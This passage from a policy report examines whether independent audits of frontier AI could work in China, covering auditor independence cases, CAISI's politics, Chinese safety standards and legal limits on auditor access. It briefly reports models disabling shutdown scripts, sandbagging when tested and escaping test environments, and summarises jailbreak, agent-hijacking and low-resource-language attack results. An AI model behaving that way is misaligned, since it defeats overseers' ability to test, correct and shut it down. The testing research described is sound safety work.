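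Political influence continued after the separation in less direct forms. Wu and Ying (2016), in *Realizing Auditor Independence in China*, interviewed 21 company managers, independent directors, auditors and academics in Guangdong province. One director said that listed state companies had to use the same auditor as their parent company, and an auditor said that government departments recommended firms to companies. Another auditor said that when their firm bid for work at a large state company, it discovered that rival firms knew the undisclosed selection criteria through their official connections. The auditor's firm stopped bidding for such contracts.

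The interviews also show how officials can distort accounts without speaking to an auditor. Local tax offices had annual collection targets, which rose if they collected too much. Two managers described offices adjusting how much they collected to suit the target. One said that an office that had met its target early would tell companies to stop issuing sales invoices for the year. The companies then reported less revenue than they had earned. According to this manager, auditors fully understood the practice. Twenty-one interviews from one province cannot establish how common any of this was, and Wu and Ying could not get access to government officials. Still, the tax example is hard to explain as ordinary commercial pressure, because the tax office was instructing the client.

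The state also kept control of the profession as a whole. Finance departments supervise accountants, their firms and their professional institutes under Chinese law, according to the text published by CICPA, the national accountants' institute. Provincial finance departments license the firms, as IFAC's *Member Organizations* explains, and the Ministry of Finance validates individual memberships. The ministry controls the institute's staffing and budget.

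Even so, several of Wu and Ying's interviewees worried more about clients than about officials. One independent director said that an auditor who often issued qualified opinions would scare off other companies. A manager at one of the Big Four international firms said, "I think independence is mainly about risk." On that view, auditors behave well when they think misconduct would be risky for them. This falls short of the independence that Brundage and colleagues call for, but it fits the evidence that Chinese auditing improved when regulators paid attention.

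### PwC and Evergrande

In September 2024 China's finance ministry and securities regulator punished PwC Zhong Tian, PwC's member firm in mainland China. The firm had approved the 2019 and 2020 accounts of Hengda, the property developer Evergrande's main business in mainland China. Hengda had overstated its revenue over those two years by about 564 billion yuan (roughly $80 billion).

PwC Zhong Tian lost 441 million yuan (about $62 million) in fines and confiscated income. The ministry also suspended it from business for six months and shut its Guangzhou branch. The securities regulator said that the auditors had ignored the fraud and even condoned it. By the regulator's count, 88 percent of the firm's records of visits to property projects did not match what its staff had done.

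The published findings suggest that PwC lacked commercial independence from Evergrande, which it audited from the company's Hong Kong listing in 2009 until January 2023. The authorities said the auditors skipped work and accepted what a large client told them, but did not suggest that any official had asked for a clean report. PwC's international name and methods did not protect investors, which weakens the case for solving China's independence problem by bringing in a foreign brand.

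Chinese regulators caught the failure late. Evergrande had defaulted in December 2021, so investors and home buyers knew something was badly wrong long before the regulators published their findings. Outsiders who voiced suspicions took a risk. Andrew Left, an American short seller who stood to profit from a fall in Evergrande's share price, called the company insolvent in 2012. A Hong Kong tribunal later found his report misleading and in 2016 barred him from trading in the city for five years. His report came well before the accounts for which PwC was punished, and the tribunal may have been right about it, but the ruling probably discouraged other skeptics.

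The timing also matters for political independence. By 2024 Evergrande was in liquidation and its founder was in custody, so exposing its auditor embarrassed nobody the leadership still wanted to protect. The case shows that Chinese authorities will punish a prominent auditor severely. It gives little idea of what would have happened to an auditor who refused to approve Evergrande's accounts in 2019, when local governments depended on developers to buy their land.

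### The carbon verifiers

China opened a national carbon market for power companies in July 2021. The companies must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so reporting lower emissions saves them money. The emissions figure depends partly on laboratory tests of the coal they burn. A plant without acceptable tests had to use a high default figure, which gave plants a financial reason to pay for favorable laboratory reports.

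In March 2022 the environment ministry named four consulting, testing and verification firms that it accused of misconduct, including tampering with test reports, faking coal samples and issuing verification reports with unsound conclusions. Inspection teams sent out by the ministry in late 2021 had found the problems.

Power companies, unlike Evergrande, did not have to pay their own verifiers. Provincial environment departments organized the verification and could hire private firms with public money. The departments still had not stopped the bad reports, and carbon firms could also earn money by advising power companies. A regulation that took effect in 2024 bars a firm from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province, which suggests that the government saw this overlap as part of the problem.

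Commercial independence failed again, this time through a side business, and the central government again caught it. Local politics may have contributed, because a provincial government has an interest in keeping its power companies solvent and may not press a verifier to check carefully. However, the ministry blamed the firms, and its account gives no evidence that provincial officials ordered false reports.

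These cases are consistent with the careful version of the argument but count against the sweeping one. Beijing can discover and punish bad auditing when it wants accurate numbers and someone lower down does not. This could help a frontier AI audit if, for example, a developer had hidden the theft of its model from the authorities. It would help much less if the audit found a dangerous capability in a model that the leadership was promoting abroad or the security services were using. No Chinese case shows an auditor publishing against Beijing's wishes and keeping its business.

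### The Gujarat experiment

If most known failures are commercial, it matters whether anyone can fix them in a country with weak institutions. The best evidence comes from India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in the west of the country (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

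Gujarat had required outside environmental audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and sent the results to the regulator. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their license for false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. China's personal-information rules set a similar limit.

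In practice the system produced very little information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken. Regulators, auditors and people at the plants agreed privately that the numbers were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

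- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse or replace its auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not where the colleges would go. The median back-check took place 10 days after the audit visit.
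- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at some plants under the old rules to measure misreporting by the auditors. They found that 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking implausibly low.

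Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points. Relative to the back-checks, the pollution levels they reported were 50 to 70 percent higher than those reported under the old rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group, which makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest people.

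The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. That makes sense, because Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and those plants could no longer buy a report that hid their emissions.

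Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the back-checks. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also explain why each part depends on the others. Higher pay alone would still allow side payments, and back-checks alone would still let a lenient auditor attract clients. Under the old rules, a limit on repeat audits had not prevented widespread false reporting.

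Much of this could work for AI. A regulator could assign accredited auditors to developers, pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would do less than in Gujarat, where 18 audit firms worked under it in the first year and 27 in the second. Only a handful of groups can test a frontier model, and some of them already know each other and the developers well. Back-checks would also be harder, because there is no agreed way to measure a company's safety culture as there is for a chimney's emissions.

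We can learn much less from the experiment about political pressure, because there was hardly any. The regulator had helped design the reform and wanted accurate readings, while researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors. Neither the regulator nor the researchers are known to have wanted a dirty plant to look clean, and the back-checkers had no reason to fear the government if they reported that a plant was dirty.

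Under a government that did want a particular answer, the same design could be harmful. If a ministry runs the central pool and decides which auditors may join, the auditors depend on the ministry instead of the company. That might be an improvement for a Chinese audit of ordinary commercial claims, since Beijing often wants to know what companies are hiding from it. In an audit meant to persuade Washington, it would remove the objection that the auditor depends on the company but strengthen the objection that the auditor depends on the government. A pool could avoid this only if people outside the ministry held the money and chose the auditors, and if the back-checkers worked somewhere officials could not reach them.

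### The Western record in 2026

Western countries have not solved the commercial problem either. Companies there usually choose and pay their own auditors for financial accounts, credit ratings and much consumer product testing, just as a Chinese developer pays its own tester. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentive this creates. After Enron, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform that passed did not include that rule.

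The recent history of CAISI weakens the claim that political independence is the West's advantage. In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he was out within days. Accounts of the reason differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said that the Commerce Department had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

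There is good reason to keep a recent Anthropic employee from running the body that tests Anthropic's models, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for such moves. But a waiting period would have applied before the appointment and to people from every company. Removing one person days into the job, reportedly over ties to a company in dispute with the government, gives the next director reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

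That director, Chris Fall, left after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Fall's resignation in July and an official's statement that the appointment had always been temporary. The head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director.

In June officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some secrecy about hacking is easy to defend, but pausing all the center's public reports on models goes much further than that requires.

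On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican US senator, wrote to two senior White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. His letter, released as Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), praised the center's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August, other members of Congress began asking about the center's silence.

None of this had restored publication by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center still had no permanent head and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the new reporting line anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. The center, by then renamed CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people thought that being closer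 to the president might bring it more money and influence. That is possible, but being closer to the president would hardly make the center more independent.

The US therefore has one clear advantage over China here, because a senator from the president's own party can object in public and reporters can follow the story. This makes a failure harder to hide, but five months of complaints did not get the reports published. A Chinese official deciding whether to believe CAISI's assessment of an American model would have good reason to ask who had approved it.

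American readers were better off because CAISI was not their only source. METR, which is outside the government, published its October review of Anthropic while CAISI was silent. Because Anthropic had a right of veto, METR was more independent politically than commercially, while the reverse was true of CAISI. Concordia AI, China's nearest equivalent to METR, warned in August about rising risks, but it could do so without contradicting a ministry about a named company.

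## What counts as safe

Even an auditor free from outside pressure would need criteria for judging a model. China has detailed criteria for public AI services, but they mostly test whether a model's answers comply with Chinese law. Auditors from Beijing and London could therefore test the same model honestly and still disagree about whether it was safe.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese speakers can distinguish the two by adding another word, as in food *anquan* (food safety) and national *anquan* (national security). Engineers write "functional *anquan*" for equipment that won't hurt anyone if it fails. "AI *anquan*" on its own could mean either safety or security.

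The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators choose between them inconsistently. The word appears twice on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), translated as "Safety" in the document's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The requirements behind the filing procedure have also been translated both ways. AGORA's English version of the 2024 text has "Safety" in its title, while Conventus Law used "Security" for an early draft.

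Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Asia Society that the working definition of "safety" was security and information control. A Western delegate who hears a Chinese official promise AI safety may therefore think of AI escaping human control when the official means control of online content. But Chinese institutes also use the word for safety, *anquan*, for tests of deception and hacking, so a reader who takes every mention of it to mean censorship will overlook this work.

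The ambiguity between safety and security is less of a problem for auditing than it might be, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover both together. Auditors can also describe what they asked a model and what they counted as a bad answer, which matters more than the English label. It is harder to agree on whether political content belongs in a safety test at all.

### What the filing standard measures

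The national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sorts its 31 risks into five groups:

- Eight are violations of "core socialist values", the party-state's official creed. They include subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, terrorism and pornography.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, religion, sex or age.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets.
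- Seven are harms to individuals, including defamation, breaches of privacy and damage to physical or mental health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

None of the 31 is specifically about helping someone make a pathogen or about a model escaping human control. The 2024 version did tell providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it gave them no test questions or pass marks for any of this.

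The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from this bank to apply the 90 percent pass mark, and at least 300 from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

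The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse to discuss China.

Here is how a hypothetical model might do:

| Test | Result | Rate | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank, 1,000 questions | 912 acceptable answers | 91.2% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Should refuse, 300 questions | 282 refusals | 94% | At least 95% | Fail |
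| Should answer, 300 questions | 12 refusals | 4% | At most 5% | Pass |

The model fails because it refused 282 questions in the second test and needed to refuse 285. With a margin this small, the result can depend on which questions are drawn. Suppose the model would refuse exactly 470 of the 500 questions in the full refusal bank, which is also 94 percent. It would still pass on about one in six random draws of 300. A company that quietly made four draws and submitted the best would have roughly an even chance of passing. Since companies usually assess themselves, this is a good reason for somebody else to draw the sample.

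With a single pass mark for the main bank, a model can also pass while failing completely on one risk. If 20 of the 2,000 questions cover that risk, about 10 of them will appear in a sample of 1,000. The model could get all 10 wrong and lose only one percentage point.

That may be tolerable for minor commercial violations, but it makes no sense for weapons. If a model gave dangerous help one time in ten, a person who tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰, assuming independent attempts). Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore try to find the most that a determined attacker could extract. The method would still be unsuitable for measuring the risk of biological weapons if they were added as a thirty-second risk.

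### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260 covers much more of this ground in Framework 3.0, which it published on September 14, 2026. It prepared the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from state institutes, researchers and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

**Loss of control.** In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times, using laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The risks it lists include a model seizing permissions and resources without authorization, deceiving its evaluators, hiding its real abilities or refusing instructions.

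A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of the test environment into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior casts doubt on the validity of safety tests. A Western frontier auditor would have the same worry, which the filing standard's question banks do not address.

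**Agents.** AI agents are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. TC260 groups their risks under permissions, planning, tools and memory. For instance, an attacker might hijack an agent's credentials, or distort its later decisions by planting false information in its long-term memory. A separate appendix sets out a risk-management framework for agents.

TC260 warns that attackers can now tell AI in ordinary language to carry out complex cyberattacks, and could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may attack a system without anyone telling it to.

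The 2025 version had already covered other weapons substantially. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". One of the 2025 version's countermeasures was to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. An auditor with access to the data could check whether a developer had done so, but would still have to test what the finished model could do.

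A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about AI and biological weapons the day after version 3.0 came out. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework and China's commitment to preventing misuse, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). Guo did not describe any test or threshold.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a testing system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support center admitted that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. Both organizations helped draft the framework.

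It seems auditing could fit into Li's third-party checks, though Li did not explain who would do them or what the checkers would see. TC260 also criticizes closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit. It criticizes open models too, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix every copy.

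Framework 3.0 is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may follow. But the earlier versions led to further work. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

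Extreme risks are less certain to get this treatment. CAICT ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" in a November 2025 report summarized by AI Safety in China. It judged the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and asked for monitoring and technical preparation. In July 2026, Asia Society found that regulators still focused on content and gave comparatively little attention to weapons misuse. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

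TC260's language in September was more urgent than CAICT's, and officials may have changed their minds during a year of rapid progress. But until officials set tests and pass marks for the new concerns, a Chinese developer has much more reason to worry about a model that gives a wrong answer on Taiwan than about one that hides its abilities.

### Where the criteria overlap

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine four categories of risk: intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended AI behavior; poor information security, such as theft of a model or its users' data; and social harms that emerge from use, such as addiction. Their proposal allows for national differences but does not treat agreement with a government's political positions as a test of safety.

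Some Western proposals are narrower. Anthropic (2026) suggested in June that American law require tests for four catastrophic risks, among them biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. A Chinese official could fairly object that this list omits many harms to ordinary users, including several that the filing standard covers.

CAICT, a Chinese state institute that runs its own safety tests, compared Chinese and foreign tests in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, the report found that testing approaches were similar, but foreign testers stressed frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers stressed compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Because the comparison comes from a Chinese institute, it is hard to attribute to foreign bias.

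| | Chinese criteria | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Cyber misuse, hijacked agents, deceptive models, stolen model parameters, leaks of personal data | The same risks, under misuse, unintended behavior and information security |
| Only in the Chinese criteria | Core socialist values, national image, foreign restrictions on the supply of chips and software | |
| Only in the proposal | | Whether a company's own safety claims are true, including claims about models it uses only internally |
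| Conflict | A politically sensitive answer can make a model unsafe | An auditor has no reason to fail a model for that answer |

The overlap comes mostly from Framework 3.0, and the conflict mostly from the filing standard. Developers can ignore the framework for now, but they can't launch a public service without filing.

Cybersecurity is the most promising area for a shared test. CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. A tester in London could repeat that measurement. Chinese researchers have also built PACEbench, which tests hacking ability against several connected machines with real defenses. Its first results, from 2025, are too old to show what current models can do, but its design addresses a complaint Western testers also make, that many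 hacking tests are too artificial.

### Would a shared core survive a political failure?

Countries could get around the conflict by agreeing on a shared core standard that tests for a few severe dangers, while keeping their own rules for everything else. The idea has some support in China. Asia Society reports that several people at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 volunteered support for an international evaluation standard modeled on nuclear safeguards. In 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, proposed shared evaluation tools and joint limits on AI in sensitive weapons fields.

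Suppose a model refuses every request for help with pathogens or attack code but gives a frank account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It passes the core tests but fails content security. In theory, this is easy to handle because the auditor can report the weapons result, which means the same in every country, and the CAC can refuse the filing on separate grounds. The CAC keeps its power over content, and a buyer in Brazil can still use the weapons result.

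A Chinese auditor would have to certify that a model was safe in important respects after the authorities had rejected it. Officials would probably see a certificate that read only "safe" as a challenge. A narrow report on particular tests would be easier to defend and more accurate.

The standard would come under more strain in the opposite case, where a model satisfied every political requirement but still gave useful help to someone planning a biological attack. China's current pass marks wouldn't necessarily stop such a model, so accepting the core would mean holding back a product that had met the existing requirements. If the developer were a national champion, Beijing would have to decide whether it wanted the shared standard enough to do that.

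Politics may also affect the results of technical tests. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time when a request contained no politically sensitive words. The figure rose to about 27 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but did not prove it. If CrowdStrike was right, an auditor who avoided political words to keep a test neutral could miss a security flaw.

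### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The American government has also mixed security and politics in a test. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It downloaded the DeepSeek models' published parameters and ran the models on its own computers.

Some of the tests would fit easily into a shared core. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions where the agents would find them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests,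 compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with party talking points. When the DeepSeek results came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used them to warn against relying on foreign AI.

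A Chinese tester could repeat the hijacking tests on the same model and might well get the same result. The narrative test would be much harder to share, because Chinese regulators may require some of the answers that CAISI marked down. The two positions are not equally sound on every question, since a false account of a documented event is false in both countries. But Beijing would almost certainly reject a shared standard that included such questions, which is the practical reason for leaving them out.

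In February 2025, after South Korea and Australia restricted DeepSeek on government devices, China's foreign ministry objected to governments stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology. CAISI's narrative scores later made it easier to repeat that complaint about its other findings, which deserved a technical answer.

DeepSeek had given a partial technical answer before CAISI published its results. In safety material that accompanied its September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that an external risk-control system improved safety considerably. People who download the model don't automatically get that system, so CAISI's results conflict less with DeepSeek's own account than the political dispute suggests.

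Chinese officials bring geopolitics into their safety documents too. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk and accuses unnamed countries of using them to obstruct development. The US government defends its controls on advanced chips as a security measure, and no test of a model could settle this disagreement.

### The same model in another language

Even where governments agree on the danger, a model's safety test results in one language may not hold in another. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages could get harmful help for 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then.

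There is far more training data in Chinese than in Zulu, so the gap is probably smaller for Chinese. Culture can still change the result, because testers have to know which stereotypes and insults to look for. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence examined this in late 2024 through the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in which testers deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave.

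The organizers brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to Singapore from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. More than 300 people also took part online. They tested four models, made by AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, and looked for biased answers in English and in their own languages.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the successful attempts and English for 30.6 percent. The exercise shows that local testers could find many failures that an English-only test would have missed. These percentages don't establish that the models failed more than twice as often in regional languages, because that would depend on how many attempts people made in each language group.

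In 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes, with Singapore among the leaders, ran a more controlled comparison. The testers tried two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and jailbreaking. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. They also couldn't rely on an AI model alone to grade the answers and needed people who knew the language to check them.

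A shared core would therefore need more than translations of questions written elsewhere. A Chinese institute would be well placed to write and grade the Mandarin tests, but China was not a member of the network that ran the 2025 exercise.

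## Access: what secrecy laws, export rules and open weights let an auditor see

An auditor can apply a standard only to the evidence it can see. Developers hold most of that evidence, and the Chinese and American governments both treat some of it as a matter of national security. Their rules restrict foreign auditors much more than domestic ones. Chinese developers publish the weights, or trained parameters, of many of their best models, which partly makes up for these restrictions.

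### What the auditor of a whole company needs

Brundage and colleagues want access to grow with the level of assurance. For an audit of a whole company, their proposal comes down to six kinds of evidence:

- Model internals are the trained parameters and the activity inside the model as it works. They can help an auditor find abilities that ordinary conversation doesn't bring out.
- Training records show what data went into the model, and whether the developer trained it on the questions in its own safety tests.
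- Records of computing use can expose a large training run that the company has not mentioned.
- Security records, such as access logs and reports of practice break-ins, show how hard it would be to steal the model.
- Board papers and launch approvals show who knew about a danger and decided to go ahead.
- Staff interviews show whether people follow the written procedures.

To make this tolerable for the company, the proposal suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive papers on company premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize material that no outsider may read. These methods work well for trade secrets but are less useful where secrecy laws apply, because a contract cannot authorize a disclosure that the law prohibits.

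### Chinese rules on secrets and data

The State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, binds everyone in China. It covers a private developer's sensitive files only if an authorized body has classified them or they contain classified material from elsewhere, such as a military customer. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are less serious than state secrets but could still do harm if they leaked. Chinese organizations can get official approval to handle classified work, but a foreign-owned firm is unlikely to get it.

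China's Data Security Law of 2021 bans anyone in the country from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A private auditor is neither of these, so this ban doesn't stop it from reading a developer's files in Beijing. If a foreign authority asks for the files, however, the ban applies to Chinese and foreign auditors alike. The long dispute over American inspectors' access to Chinese audit papers involved the same kind of restriction. CAISI would be a borderline recipient, since it has no enforcement powers of its own but was set up within the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. Other rules require a government security assessment before a company sends abroad large volumes of personal information or anything officials have designated "important data".

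Since 2023 China's Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The offense requires a foreign connection, which a Chinese firm would normally lack if it audited a developer for a Chinese insurer but would have if it did the same work as a subcontractor for the US nonprofit METR.

Export control is the newest obstacle. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would also be exempt. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

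The draft would ban the export of some technology outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Both abilities are among those a foreign safety tester would most want to measure.

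The table shows how these rules would affect an auditor that already has the developer's consent.

| Evidence | Main Chinese obstacle | Chinese auditor | Foreign auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Draft export controls | Free to examine them inside China | May need a license to take a copy abroad, and could not take some models at all |
| Training records | Data and privacy law | Can read them in China, with duties to protect personal data | Needs official clearance to send important data or large amounts of personal data abroad |
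| Computing use | State secrets, where the government or military is a customer | Needs clearance for the classified part | Can't see the classified part |
| Security records | State secrets and counter-espionage law | Few limits on reading them | Risks an accusation of spying |
| Board papers | State secrets and work secrets | May need approval to read government material | Can't see government material, and may not know what is missing |
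| Staff interviews | Counter-espionage law and rules on surveys for foreigners | Few limits | May need a licensed Chinese survey firm, and puts staff at risk |

Under the draft export controls, a foreign auditor would not need a license to test a model through an API, which is the shallowest kind of testing, but would need one for deeper testing. The rules are less clear for an auditor who examines the parameters on a locked computer in Beijing, because no file would cross the border but the auditor might leave with technical knowledge that the controls are meant to keep in China.

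Board papers can contain government material even at a private company. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A company's notes of such a meeting might be the only evidence of why it held a model back, but an official could reasonably call those notes a work secret.

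US export controls complicate access to computing records. They restrict which chips Chinese companies can obtain, so a full inventory of a developer's hardware might be evidence of a violation. An American auditor who had seen the inventory could receive a subpoena for it, so even a developer with an excellent safety record would have a good reason to keep that auditor out.

The rules may get tighter. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials were considering whether to make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offense under the National Security Law of 2015. Without an exception for authorized audits, such a rule could frighten Chinese auditors too.

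Foreign regulators have also met resistance. According to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's business promotion center, China's justice ministry ruled in August 2026 that the European Union had improperly exercised jurisdiction outside its borders by investigating the retailer JD.com under EU subsidy rules. A European regulator that demanded a Chinese AI developer's internal safety records could expect a similar response.

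Chinese law therefore leaves a Chinese auditor fairly free to examine a developer, provided that the developer agrees and officials approve access to any classified documents, but it is much more restrictive about what the auditor may pass on. Rules from 2021 forbid giving a foreigner details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product, unless the foreigner supplies that product. A domestic audit could work under these laws. An auditor trying to convince the US government could send its conclusions abroad but much less of the evidence, at least until there are reliable ways to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

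### The risk to investigators

On March 20, 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and other clients. They detained the five employees there, all Chinese citizens, and closed the office. In July, Beijing's statistics bureau imposed penalties of about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) on the firm for carrying out surveys for foreign clients without approval. The authorities had freed all five employees by March 2025.

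A missing survey permit hardly explains two years in detention. News reports linked the raid to the firm's research on forced labor in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, but the authorities never gave a full public account. This vagueness is a large part of the danger, because a firm can't teach its staff to follow limits that nobody has explained. The survey charge could also apply to audit work, since a foreign auditor who gave a developer's engineers a questionnaire about safety culture might need the same kind of approval.

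The people jailed were local staff. A foreign AI auditor in China would also need Chinese colleagues to read documents and conduct interviews, and those colleagues would face most of the risk if officials changed their minds about the project.

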